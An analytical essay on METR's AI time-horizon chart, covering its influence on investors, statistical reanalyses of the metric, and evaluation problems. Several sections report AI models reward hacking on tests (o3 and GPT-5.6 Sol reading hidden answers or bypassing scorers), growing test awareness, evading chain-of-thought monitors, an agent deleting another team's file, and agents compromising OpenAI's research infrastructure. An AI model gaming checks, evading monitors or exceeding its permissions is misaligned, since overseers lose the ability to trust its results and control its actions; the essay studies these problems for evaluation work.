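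The most quoted remark about the chart's financial importance comes from roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee. In November 2025 he called the chart "a load bearing institution on which our global stock markets depend", according to *Measuring Is Not Enough Anymore* (2026), an essay by someone who once contributed a task to METR's suite. The post received about 800 likes, but it reads like a joke, and neither the post nor its popularity shows that anyone traded shares because of METR. The same essay mentions an Atlantic article by Rogé Karma that used time horizons as evidence against the claim that AI is a financial bubble. Even Witkin, who thinks the chart's design is inadequate, acknowledges that people see it as a critical bellwether.

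This evidence establishes that investors pay attention to the metric, but not that it has changed their investments. The former contributor thinks it likely that the chart brought more venture funding into AI, because venture capitalists tend to follow one another and Sequoia is the most famous firm. Goel also suspects, from many anecdotes, that the chart has influenced large investment decisions, but he says he has not been in any boardrooms. Better evidence would be a fund saying that it invested more, or sooner, because of a METR result.

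### Do companies try to raise the number?

The former contributor also believes that AI companies explicitly aim for higher scores on METR's chart, and that this accounts for a noticeable part of short-term progress. The company employee denies that METR has any influence on the work. Neither gives evidence that an outsider could check. The contributor has worked on several evaluation projects but doesn't claim to have seen a company's plans. The employee has seen at least one company from the inside, but has an interest in denying that it chases benchmark scores and can't speak for its competitors.

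OpenAI's public statements fit the employee's version better. Its goals concern automated research, it has its own estimate of task length, and it heavily uses the agents it is trying to improve. It is harder to dismiss the more modest claim that METR's chart drew attention to long tasks and so encouraged companies to work on them. Goel, who has written a research paper on long tasks, credits the chart with getting the research community to care more about them. He thinks this is good because long tasks are a better guide to AI's economic effects than ordinary test scores.

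### Does publishing the chart do more harm than good?

The former contributor mainly argues that METR's chart is more useful to the AI industry than to the public. This argument doesn't depend on companies chasing the number. AI companies, investors and suppliers profit from automating work, while everyone else bears much of the risk, so the contributor thinks information about progress does most harm when the industry can make better use of it than the public can. In the contributor's view, many people use advanced AI every day and already have a good sense of what it can do, whereas the chart gives investors an unusually solid argument for putting in more money. The essay compares the chart to Moore's law, which it says also helped bring about the growth it described.

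The METR author draws the opposite conclusion from the same difference in knowledge. Companies already believe that AI could soon improve itself and are openly working towards it. The public mostly doesn't believe this, so it has more to learn from the chart. METR also uses its results to advise policymakers and help companies write safety policies. The author concedes that a famous benchmark inevitably creates some hype during a boom, but considers the project's overall effect highly positive. METR has taken some precautions against hype, such as not publishing a leaderboard.

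OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) supports the METR author on this point, observing that most of the world still thought of AI as "chatbots and better search". The former contributor also admits that most people's impressions are about six months out of date. If horizons double every four months, that delay would lead people to underestimate them almost threefold.

People who know how fast AI is improving may also become more cautious. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that Pachocki published a post about the growing dangers when OpenAI published its September post. He called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and mandatory safety rules. He has far better information than METR's chart provides, so his appeal isn't evidence of the chart's influence, but it does show that the industry doesn't use information about progress only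 to go faster. The former contributor sees the chart's value to governments as the best argument against the essay's own position, but is unsure whether governments draw the right conclusions from it.

A later incident weakens one part of the METR author's defence. The author thought the chart was unlikely to push AI past a dangerous threshold in the near term, partly because more capable agents had misbehaved somewhat less than expected. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it temporarily shut down the system it used to run training. If longer horizons bring more incidents of this kind, each month by which the chart speeds up progress does more harm than the author assumed.

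A rough calculation suggests how far the chart could bring AI progress forward. If it persuades investors to pay for 10% more computing power than they otherwise would, and a model's horizon grows in proportion to its computing power, horizons become 10% longer. At a doubling time of four months, they would have grown that much in about two and a half weeks anyway. To bring progress forward by six months, the chart would have to attract enough money to multiply computing power by 2.8. Enthusiastic essays by venture firms don't make an effect that large likely. But a head start could grow if it allowed AI to take over AI research sooner.

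### What the dates rule out

A reader of the former contributor's essay objected that METR's chart can't have affected any model from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because Anthropic had released them all before METR published the chart on March 19, 2025. This is correct, and the same objection applies to the faster growth that began in 2024. The reader also argued that the trend is more like a law of physics than like Moore's law, because progress follows from computing power, training data and new discoveries. That goes too far, because people still decide how much computing power to buy.

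The dates don't rule out an effect on later models. Horizons have kept doubling about every four months since the chart appeared, much as they did in 2024, so the trend shows no jump that METR could have caused. The steady pace doesn't rule out an effect either. If growth would otherwise have slowed, as some forecasters expected, extra money or effort inspired by the chart could have helped sustain it.

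How soon such an effect would appear depends on the decision. A company can change what it trains a model on within months, so models from late 2025 onwards could already reflect a choice to concentrate on long tasks. Data centres take much longer to build. If one takes two years, money that investors committed in January 2026 after reading Sequoia's essay would not add computing power until early 2028.

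## Statistical reanalyses: how easily the number moves

In 2025, a company could have lengthened its model's measured horizon by improving on a small number of tasks. The best models' horizons that year were mostly between one and four hours, and Goel, in his critique of METR's chart, counted only 14 tasks of that length in TH1. METR had kept the suite small because good tasks are expensive to write. In a reply to abstractapplic's *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor* (2025), Kwa explained that his team had made about the fewest tasks that would give acceptable error bars.

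With so few tasks, weakness in one subject can determine a model's result. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the leading model when METR published its paper, succeeded in almost 60% of its attempts at tasks between one and two hours, which suggests a 50% horizon of well over an hour. METR's fitted curve gave 59 minutes, because the model failed every task between two and four hours. Goel counted only six tasks in that range, most of them from cybersecurity contests. Some extra training in cybersecurity might have raised the published figure noticeably.

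### What two more tasks are worth

A developer could raise its agent's time horizon by about 22% if the agent learned to solve two more tasks. This estimate assumes that the agent completes every task shorter than its horizon and fails every longer one, and that the 14 tasks are spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale between one hour and four. That range covers two doublings, so each doubling contains seven tasks, and solving two more raises the horizon by two sevenths of a doubling.

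| Additional tasks solved | Rise in the horizon | Equivalent progress if horizons double every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2.5 weeks |
| 2 | 22% | 5 weeks |
| 4 | 49% | 10 weeks |
| 7 | 100% | 4 months |

METR's actual fit is more complicated, because it gives less weight to tasks from large families and estimates a separate slope for each model. But a model that learns a task usually starts to succeed on all of its runs at once. Drew Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that a model's runs at the same task all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases, compared with the roughly 60% expected if runs were independent.

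Readers of the chart can't distinguish a 22% gain from luck. When METR changed its testing software, it reran Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the TH1 tasks, and the model's horizon rose 34%, from 122 to 164 minutes. Yet METR (2026) found no statistically significant difference between the model's scores on the old and new software.

TH1.1 made long horizons less sensitive to individual tasks, though not at every length. If its 31 longest tasks were spread evenly between eight and 30 hours, solving two more would lengthen a horizon in that range by about 9%, compared with 21% for the 14 such tasks in TH1. But only about five of the 31 take 16 hours or longer, so a model whose horizon had reached 16 hours would still gain almost 30% from solving two more.

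The extra tasks also narrowed the error bars for a while. The upper limit for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times the estimate on TH1 and 2.3 times on TH1.1. The error bars widened again when better models reached the longest tasks, of which the suite has few. The interval Lee cites for Claude Opus 4.6, from five to 66 hours, spans 3.7 doublings, or about 15 months of progress at the four-month pace.

### Whether the curve creates the trend

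Goel also had a more basic objection, that the horizon might add little to plain accuracy. He reproduced the exponential trend using only the overall share of tasks each model had solved, ignoring which tasks they were, and fitting METR's curve with the same slope of 0.7 for every model. He also thought the trend was close to a tautology, since METR adds only models it expects to push the frontier, and a new model that solves one more task will almost inevitably continue the line.

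He is right that overall accuracy is nearly enough. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) uses the same shortcut to estimate horizons on other organisations' benchmarks. For benchmarks with only total scores available, it assumes a slope of about 0.6 and solves for the horizon. Once the slope is fixed, the result depends on how many tasks a model solves, not which ones. Nguyen and Fithian estimated a general ability score for each model from all of its results, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). The horizon is therefore close to an overall grade on the suite, converted into hours. A developer can raise that grade by improving a model on any large group of tasks in the suite, including tasks much shorter or longer than the horizon.

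The charge of tautology is weaker. A METR employee, speaking personally, replied that many different curves fit the data and still give an exponential trend, and showed this with a deliberately crude straight line. Another reader pointed out that solving one more task continues the trend only if it happens at the right time. If the next model had arrived two years later with the same score, the line would have bent. Fitting the curves doesn't involve release dates, so it cannot produce a steady pace over time.

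However, choosing only record-breaking models hides disappointing releases. Epoch AI, which uses the same selection by default, checks its results by repeating the analysis with main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Others defended recent horizons by citing the six years of steady growth before them and similar trends on other benchmarks. This is a good reason not to dismiss the trend because of 14 tasks. It is much weaker evidence about whether the models of 2025 had been trained on tasks like METR's, because GPT-2 and GPT-3 could not have been.

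Goel also suspected that human time predicted AI success well only for tasks of under a minute. A reader tested this by running METR's published code without the SWAA tasks. The models' average success still fell by about seven or eight percentage points for each doubling of task length, almost exactly as before, but human time explained only 51% of the variation between tasks, down from 83%. Among the tasks that matter for current models, about half the variation in difficulty comes from something other than length, so a developer has plenty of room to choose tasks that are easier to learn than their length suggests.

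### Why the newest models are the easiest to misjudge

The models that attract most attention are also the ones whose horizons depend most on METR's choices. Alexander Barry, in a note for METR (2026), explains the mistake that METR corrected in March 2026. METR's software was meant to choose the curve that fitted each model's results best. Instead it in effect maximized

10 × L − b²

where L measures how well the curve fits and b is its slope. The second term penalized steep curves, so all the curves came out slightly too flat. For a strong model, which succeeds on most of the suite, a flatter curve takes longer to fall to 50%, and its horizon comes out too long. For a weak model, the horizon comes out too short. Removing the penalty cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

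Barry then tried other reasonable ways of doing the calculation. Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model at the time, moved the most:

| Change to the calculation | 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counts as a success | about 9 h |
| All models have the same slope | about 8 h 20 min |
| Adjustment for errors in task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Only the tasks METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
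| Private tasks, with the adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

The second row implies that METR would have published a shorter horizon for Opus 4.6 if the model had never failed an easy task. A few failures on very short tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. Training Opus 4.6 on the easiest tasks in the suite would therefore have lowered its 50% horizon, although its 80% horizon would almost have doubled. Barry found no comparable drop for other models.

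The shared-slope curve in the third row deserves some weight because it best predicted results on task families left out of the fit. Giving every model its own slope, as METR does, seems to add more noise than information.

Task lengths are another source of error. Barry estimates that 80% of single human attempts are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. Because of this noise, the tasks listed as longest are likely to be ones whose lengths METR overestimated, which lengthens the horizons of the models that solve them. To correct for this, Barry added more random error to the task lengths, measured how much the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero error. The method is rough, since adding about as much noise as the data already contain sometimes left the horizon of Opus 4.6 unchanged and sometimes more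 than doubled it.

Of the reanalyses, the one restricted to private tasks comes closest to showing how much a developer could raise a model's horizon by improving at one kind of work. METR has published about 15% of the suite, including all five RE-Bench tasks. Excluding these public tasks changes most models' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but cuts Claude Opus 4.6's by 40%. Almost all of the difference comes from RE-Bench. On four of the RE-Bench tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in an average of 25% of attempts and Opus 4.6 in about 97%.

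Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also good at similar optimization problems outside the suite, so Barry considers the scores legitimate. But one model's progress on a few machine-learning problems accounts for the difference between a time horizon of about seven hours and one of 12. Anthropic had good reason to want that progress for its own research. A company that wanted only a better place on the chart could have got the same result by training on the same kind of problem.

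All the values for Opus 4.6 in the table lie inside METR's published interval. Barry thinks the choice of tasks is still the main source of uncertainty, often by a factor of two in each direction. In a January 2026 comparison, for example, the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 was 2.1 times that of GPT-5 on the TH1 tasks but only 1.5 times on the TH1.1 tasks.

Marcus suggests paying more attention to higher success rates, which the best models still don't reach on some of the suite's tasks. But researchers disagree even more about how long the 80% horizon is. Barry's alternative curves lengthen it by up to 100% for recent models. Jonas Moss argues in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (2026) that METR's 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

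### Equal multiples are not equal gains

A jump in the horizon can also reflect a range of task lengths over which difficulty barely rises. Nguyen and Fithian found such a range between two and 30 minutes. They tested this by fitting a flexible curve, shared by all the models, to some task families and predicting the results on the rest. The curve's predictions were more accurate than a straight line's on all 12 of their measures.

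Most of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. The new curve changed some of these horizons so much that they fell outside METR's 95% confidence intervals. The old and new curves are nearly the same for the strongest models.

On METR's chart, the step from two minutes to 30 counts as almost four doublings, or more than two years of progress at the seven-month pace. By METR's own figures, the best models covered most of that range between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o1 in December 2024. They needed a much smaller gain in ability than four doublings would require elsewhere on the chart, so some of the growth in those years was easier to achieve. This does not explain the fast growth since then, because later models were already past that range.

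Nguyen and Fithian warn that tasks longer than 30 hours may also be unusually flat or steep, which would complicate any search for signs of gaming. If horizons shot up on a flat stretch of a new suite, developers could appear to have trained for it when their models had only become slightly better at everything. A steep stretch could hide real training on similar tasks, because the horizon would barely move.

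### Comparison with a general index

If developers had singled out METR's suite for training, horizons should have grown faster than scores on a broad range of tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is the obvious comparison because it combines many benchmarks into one score. It may also be less attractive as a target because it has no unit that a layperson would recognise.

Naam cites a rule of thumb that, among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled for about every five-point rise in ECI. If models were trained to do well on METR's suite, each doubling would come with a smaller rise in ECI than the last.

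The acceleration of 2024 shows no sign of such a change, since horizons and the ECI both began rising about twice as fast. The evidence from after METR published its chart is less clear. Claude Mythos Preview was well above the earlier trend on METR's chart but, as Marcus pointed out, not on the ECI. One would expect this difference if the model had been trained for tasks like METR's, but also if the suite had almost no tasks left for it to fail. METR's lower limit for the model's horizon was only 8.5 hours.

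Naam reproduces a later calculation by Benjamin Todd, the founder of the career-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, who used Anthropic's internal version of the index to estimate that the best models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. METR's result for GPT-6 Astra on the new TH2 suite, about a working week, is close to that. This suggests that earlier models did not owe much of their horizons to familiarity with the old tasks, because otherwise the new suite should have given a result well below Todd's estimate. However, the comparison involves different companies' models, and two errors could have cancelled out.

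So horizons have not clearly risen faster than the index. But Witkin argued in a discussion on the AI news site Transformer that the leading companies aggressively tune their models for all of these benchmarks, and that many of the benchmarks share METR's problems with unrealistic tasks and guessed completion times. If he is right, the agreement between the horizon and the index can show at most that developers have not targeted METR's suite more than the other benchmarks.

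Modest special treatment would be hard to detect. By Naam's rule, an 80% horizon that is 22% too long corresponds to only about 1.4 extra ECI points. Todd's estimate converts ECI into hours using a relationship from METR's earlier measurements, so it is not fully independent of them.

### One model's value and the doubling time

One model's horizon is much easier to distort than the long-run doubling time. The clearest evidence is ErnestScribbler's reanalysis of the human completion times, for which AI wrote nearly all the code. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, while ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, for people who failed, and for tasks that nobody completed. If the people METR timed were all unusually fast or all unusually slow, by a typical difference between one person and another, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling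 time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the measured doubling time too long. ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test this. Suppose the people who did the eight-hour tasks were twice as fast as those who did the one-hour tasks. The slower group would need 16 hours for the long tasks, so a model that progressed from the short tasks to the long ones would have gained four doublings instead of three. If the measured doubling time were four months, the true one would be three.

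The slope is also similar across different kinds of task, at least over long periods. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* reports similar, though noisier, trends on very short software tasks, on HCAST and on RE-Bench. The slope is much less stable over short periods, because the errors are largest for the newest models. Barry's adjustment for task lengths, for example, barely changes the 50% horizons of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The next table shows the doubling time up to Opus 4.6, calculated from two models at a time, using horizons of four minutes for GPT-4 and three hours for GPT-5.

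| Starting point | Opus 4.6 at 12 h | Opus 4.6 at 7 h 38 min |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 4.7 months | 5.1 months |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 3.0 months | 4.5 months |

The same correction changes the three-year figure by less than 10% but the six-month figure by 50%. Anyone who announces an acceleration after one impressive release is relying on a short-term estimate like the six-month figure.

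The definition of a horizon matters more than any of these corrections. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* measures the longest tasks on which a model is at least as reliable as METR's human baseliners. By that definition, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for the 50% horizon over the same period. Its weakness is that it depends on how often the baseliners failed, and Kwa says they often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's difficulty. Still, a forecaster who preferred this definition would expect AI to match people on long tasks in about 2026 or 2027.

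The shape of the curve remains uncertain even if its slope is measured well. Moss fitted four trends to the TH1.1 data and found that they matched it about equally well but led to very different forecasts.

To distort the long-run trend on purpose, developers would have to inflate their models' horizons by more each year. Suppose ability really doubles every seven months and they want METR to measure a doubling time of four months. They would need about 1.3 extra doublings each year. TH1 has seven tasks per doubling, so they would have to solve nine additional tasks a year. Nine tasks is not many, but a single round of training would not be enough, because the next year's nine would be longer, and after two years the measured horizon would have to be about six times too long. A company could do this alone only while it held the lead, since METR draws its line through the best models from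 all companies. Distorting one model's horizon takes only a good result on a few tasks in a single release.

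## When the model under test cheats

An agent can distort its own time horizon even if its developer has never looked at METR's chart. A model rewarded for high scores in training may also try to get them in METR's test, for example by exploiting a bug in the scoring. METR (2026) encountered this problem when testing OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release in June. The estimated 50% horizon was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR scored the runs in which the model cheated.

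### How METR finds and rescores cheating

METR's definition of cheating covers reward hacking and any strategy that the task forbids. If someone notices the cheating, METR normally scores the run as a failure, even if the scoring program recorded a success.

METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes two methods METR used to detect cheating by OpenAI's o3. On RE-Bench, staff inspected runs with suspiciously high scores and found cheating in three families of tasks. They then read every o3 run in those families and found many more attempts, which they had missed because many had failed and so hadn't produced high scores. Looking for suspiciously high scores doesn't work on HCAST, where no score can exceed 1 and a successful cheat looks the same as an honest success. METR instead had another model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, read o3's output and report anything suspicious.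 Both methods produced many false alarms, so people reviewed the flagged runs.

METR compared the two methods on RE-Bench runs by an older Claude model. The AI monitor found four real cases, and the search for high scores found three, including two that the monitor also found. A common way to estimate a total from two incomplete counts is to multiply them and divide by the overlap. This gives 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 cases, one more than the five METR knew about. The counts are far too small for a precise estimate, and the true total would be higher if both methods tended to miss the same subtle cases. METR warned that its counts might be a significant underestimate.

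METR now makes roughly 1,000 runs for each model, and any cheating that its flagging and review miss counts as a success. The suite has few very long tasks, so undetected cheating on two of them could lengthen a model's time horizon by almost 30%.

Even careful reviewers face ambiguous cases. On one task, o3 often wrongly assumed that METR had supplied the answers and wrote code to read them. METR counted this as reward hacking because the model had probably learned the habit in training. On another task, models used programming operations that the instructions prohibited. METR left that task out of its count because the models might have forgotten the rule. Telling a clever solution from an illegitimate one can also require expert knowledge.

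A model's written reasoning, or chain of thought, can help reveal cheating. METR built a classifier to look for reward hacking, and OpenAI ran it on 2,752 of METR's past queries to o3. METR read the reasoning in the 15 most suspicious cases and confirmed that the classifier had correctly identified reasoning about reward hacking. In separate experiments, METR (2025) gave models clues to an answer. When a model needed to reason in writing to use a clue, it almost always revealed enough for an automated monitor to notice that it had used one.

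### Reward hacking on METR's tasks in 2025

METR detected cheating in 0.7% of HCAST runs by an early version of o3. Cheating was more than 43 times as common on RE-Bench, which implies a rate of at least 30%, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run. METR suggested that the model cheated more there because it could see the entire scoring program, which made the program easier to bypass and may have given the model the idea of cheating. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and METR ran them with different scaffolding.

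Cheating was therefore most common among the eight-hour tasks, which would later matter most for measuring the best models.

METR saw similar behavior in Claude 3.7 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. It also tested whether o3 had misunderstood what people wanted. After o3 produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered no every time. On a different task, telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference. When METR presented that task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 attempts, though it may have recognized the story as artificial.

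METR paid its human baseliners more for better scores on the same kinds of task, yet it knew of only one who had exploited a task the way the models did. A few cheated more simply, by starting their clock late. People attempting a task honestly is therefore poor evidence that a model will do the same.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR tested Sol on TH1.1 and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had run with the same basic scaffold. In some runs the model obtained information about hidden tests or expected answers. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

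| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | about 11.3 h | 5–40 h |
| Leave out | 71 h | 13–11,400 h |
| Count as successes | over 270 h | – |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five working years.

Suppose an agent attempts a task six times. It cheats successfully in three runs, succeeds honestly in one and fails honestly in two. The same six runs give a success rate of 17% if METR counts cheating as failure, 33% if it leaves out the runs with cheating and 67% if it counts cheating as success.

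Counting cheating as failure measures how often the agent completes a task within the rules. That is useful to someone who would reject work done by cheating, but it probably understates the agent's ability, since an agent that cheated might also have been able to complete the task without cheating.

Leaving out the runs in which the agent cheated would give a fair estimate of its honest ability if it cheated at random. But if it cheats mainly when it gets stuck, the remaining runs will contain too many successes. With Sol, removing these runs also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative.

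If cheating counts as success, the result measures how often the agent gets a passing score by any means, and it is no longer really a time horizon. If people needed 20 hours to solve a task, that time shows how hard the task is, not how hard it is to find a flaw in the scoring.

The first and third rules set rough limits on honest ability, because an honest attempt in place of each cheating run would have either failed or succeeded. For Sol, the limits were too far apart to be useful. METR did not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement.

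The gap between the two limits has widened with newer OpenAI models. The GPT-5.4 figures in the next table come from Smith's *GPT-5.4 Scores 13hrs on METR Test Only When Gaming Evaluation Code*. They are less reliable than the others because the publisher labels the article as AI-generated.

| Model | Cheating counts as failure | Cheating counts as success | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 3 h 50 min | 0.5 doublings |
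| GPT-5.4 | 5.7 h | 13 h | 1.2 doublings |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 11.3 h | over 270 h | over 4.5 doublings |

Much of the difference for Sol comes from the shortage of very long tasks in the suite, so it doesn't mean that cheating increased ninefold. With a typical slope of 0.6, METR's curve gives a model with an 11.3-hour horizon a 43% chance of success on a 16-hour task. The chance is 78% for a 71-hour horizon and 92% for a 270-hour one. Roughly doubling the success rate on the longest tasks therefore makes the horizon 24 times as long, because METR has to extend the curve far beyond the tasks it has tested.

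Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a scale that shows 130 pounds for a barefoot person and over 3,000 for the same person in boots. It also notes that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos Preview. That ranking is doubtful, because METR's usual rule gives a model that frequently cheats a shorter horizon than an equally able model that rarely does.

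### Models that recognize a test

METR observed that Sol was substantially aware of its situation and reasoned about the test environment. That may make cheating easier, since an agent that realizes a program will score its work can look for ways around the program, even if it has never seen METR's tasks before. A model could also use this awareness to hide its abilities, which would make its measured horizon too short.

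OpenAI has since reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did, a finding thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The newer model was also better at evading chain-of-thought monitors in some tests. These results come from OpenAI's tests, not METR's. thezvi expects future versions to be aware of every evaluation unless OpenAI changes course. If models get better at hiding their cheating, evaluators will count more of it as success and overestimate time horizons.

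METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehavior was so obvious. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It had given a similar warning in 2025 about developers who punish a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. Such training discourages cheating but also rewards the model for cheating in ways the monitor misses.

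Low rates of reward hacking are therefore hard to interpret. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan published a comparison that used 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeated each variant five times, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* gives rates of 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 4.1% for Claude Opus 5.5, 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. OpenAI may really have reduced the problem since Sol. But it also saw more awareness of tests in Astra than before, so Astra may behave differently outside Gray Swan's scenarios.

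### What cheating reveals about training

Models receive no reward for scoring well on METR's tasks, so a model that cheats on them must have picked up the tendency earlier. METR thinks models learned to cheat during reinforcement learning, where exploiting a flaw in the scoring can earn a high reward, and then did the same on tests that resemble their training. This explanation requires only that developers train models on some kind of automatically scored tasks, which they openly do.

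The details are also evidence against developers having trained o3 on METR's own suite. In one task, o3 searched for answers that did not exist, which a model familiar with the task would have had no reason to do. Reward hacking appears in models from several companies, and in Gray Swan's scenarios as well as METR's. Gray Swan uses a broader definition, which includes crossing a boundary to reach a goal. In one of its examples, an agent asked to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

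Obvious cheating also doesn't help a company that wants a high place on METR's chart. METR counts each detected case as a failure, so the company would do better to train its models to solve the tasks honestly, or to cheat undetectably. Developers also have a commercial reason to reduce cheating, because users don't want software that only appears to work. That models still cheat suggests that developers find the behavior hard to remove.

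A developer may still have trained on tasks resembling METR's, either to raise its model's time horizon or for other reasons. Cheating isn't enough to tell whether a developer did this or trained on automatically scored tasks in general. But it does show that a model can optimize for the score during a test even if nobody at the company chose METR's number as a goal.

### What happens to the forecast

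Large errors in a single model's horizon normally have little effect on METR's forecasts, but the spread for Sol is wide enough to matter. The next table shows the doubling time to Sol (June 2026) from GPT-4 (March 2023, four minutes) and from GPT-5 (August 2025, three hours). The last column extends the trend from Sol to 167 hours, or one working month, assuming a doubling time of four months.

| Treatment of cheating | Doubling time since GPT-4 | Doubling time since GPT-5 | One-month horizon |
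|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 5.3 months | 5.5 months | October 2027 |
| Leave out | 3.9 months | 2.3 months | November 2026 |
| Count as successes | 3.3 months or less | 1.6 months or less | Already reached |

A forecaster looking only at the last ten months could see either a slowdown or a dramatic acceleration in the same runs. Even the figure for more than three years changes by almost 40%, whereas correcting for errors in task lengths changed a similar figure for Claude Opus 4.6 by less than 10%.

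The scoring rule also determines whether Sol affects METR's trend line, which depends only on record-setting models. At 11.3 hours Sol sets no record, while at 71 hours it would be far ahead of every earlier model. METR says on its web page that it publishes a horizon there once a model is public and METR has an estimate it can stand behind. If the best models also cheat most, the chart may lack the points a forecaster needs.

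METR used other evidence to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models: benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. Relying on the trend is reasonable for judging a model's risks, but it means that Sol can't serve as an independent test of the trend. If a real jump in ability had come with a lot of cheating, an evaluator who trusted the trend might have dismissed the jump.

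The later TH2 result for GPT-6 Astra was about a working week, which supports METR's judgement. If Astra was at least as capable as Sol, 270 hours was far too high for Sol and 71 hours was probably too high as well, although Astra's and Sol's results come from different suites.

But METR had to decide in June, before it had that result. Its assessment of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had relied on horizons staying below 20 hours. For Sol, the usual rule gave a horizon below that limit, but both alternatives gave one far above it. METR still judged that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, but it could no longer base that judgement on the time horizon.

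## How results on the suite compare with other work

A model's time horizon can be inflated even without cheating if training improved the model more on work that a program can score than on other work. Reinforcement learning on such work has greatly improved models' coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is poorly defined or takes a long time to confirm, such as in choosing a new research direction. If this kind of training drives progress, horizons should grow faster on METR's suite than on work that needs judgement.

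Worse results outside the suite would not be enough to show this. Suppose the suite's horizon is always ten times as long as the horizon on real work. Both then double at the same pace, and a forecaster who knows the ratio can still use METR's slope. The only correction is a delay of 3.3 doublings, or about 13 months at the four-month pace. METR's slope becomes misleading if the ratio changes. If the suite's horizon doubles every S months and the horizon on real work every W months, the gap after t months is

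G(t) = G(0) × 2^(t/S − t/W).

The table starts from a tenfold gap and assumes that the suite's horizon doubles every four months.

| Doubling time on real work | Gap after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 10-fold | 10-fold | 10-fold |
| 5 months | 15-fold | 23-fold | 35-fold |
| 7 months | 24-fold | 59-fold | 145-fold |

Researchers have to make the same comparison at two or more dates to detect a growing gap, and most of the studies so far have made the comparison only once.

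### METR's November 2026 update

In the update that introduced TH2, METR included work that needs judgement. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. Growth remained exponential on tasks with checkable results, with the 3.6-month doubling time that Faisal cites.

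In one of the judgement tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, and its researchers scored the proposals. METR designs such evaluations itself, so its staff could judge whether they would want to use a design. They considered none of them useful. In another test, models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did.

Models had still improved at designing evaluations. METR rated newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings can be true if a proposal can meet a minimum standard without being worth carrying out.

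Nobody can turn these ratings into a doubling time, because the distance between two grades has no unit. A move from clearly below the bar to just above it might correspond to one doubling of the horizon or to five. The judgement tests support the claim that models are worse at this kind of work, but they cannot show whether models are also improving at it more slowly. Matt Putz, one of the researchers behind the update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised that models did poorly on them, but thought researchers had much more to do.

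Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) points out that the distinction also affects METR's estimate of how much AI development at Anthropic had sped up, because METR measured the pace by scores on well-specified tests.

### Agents on expensive problems

Agents can struggle to achieve a result even when it is easy to check. In July 2026 METR proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget at which an AI agent and human experts produce the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the experts on smaller budgets and less on larger ones. METR based the idea on its earlier tests, in which agents often solved cheap, simple problems faster than people but fell behind as budgets grew.

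The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first trial, which used the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. To estimate the human work involved, METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours for each 1% speedup. At $150 an hour, that is roughly $2,500, a figure METR calls very uncertain.

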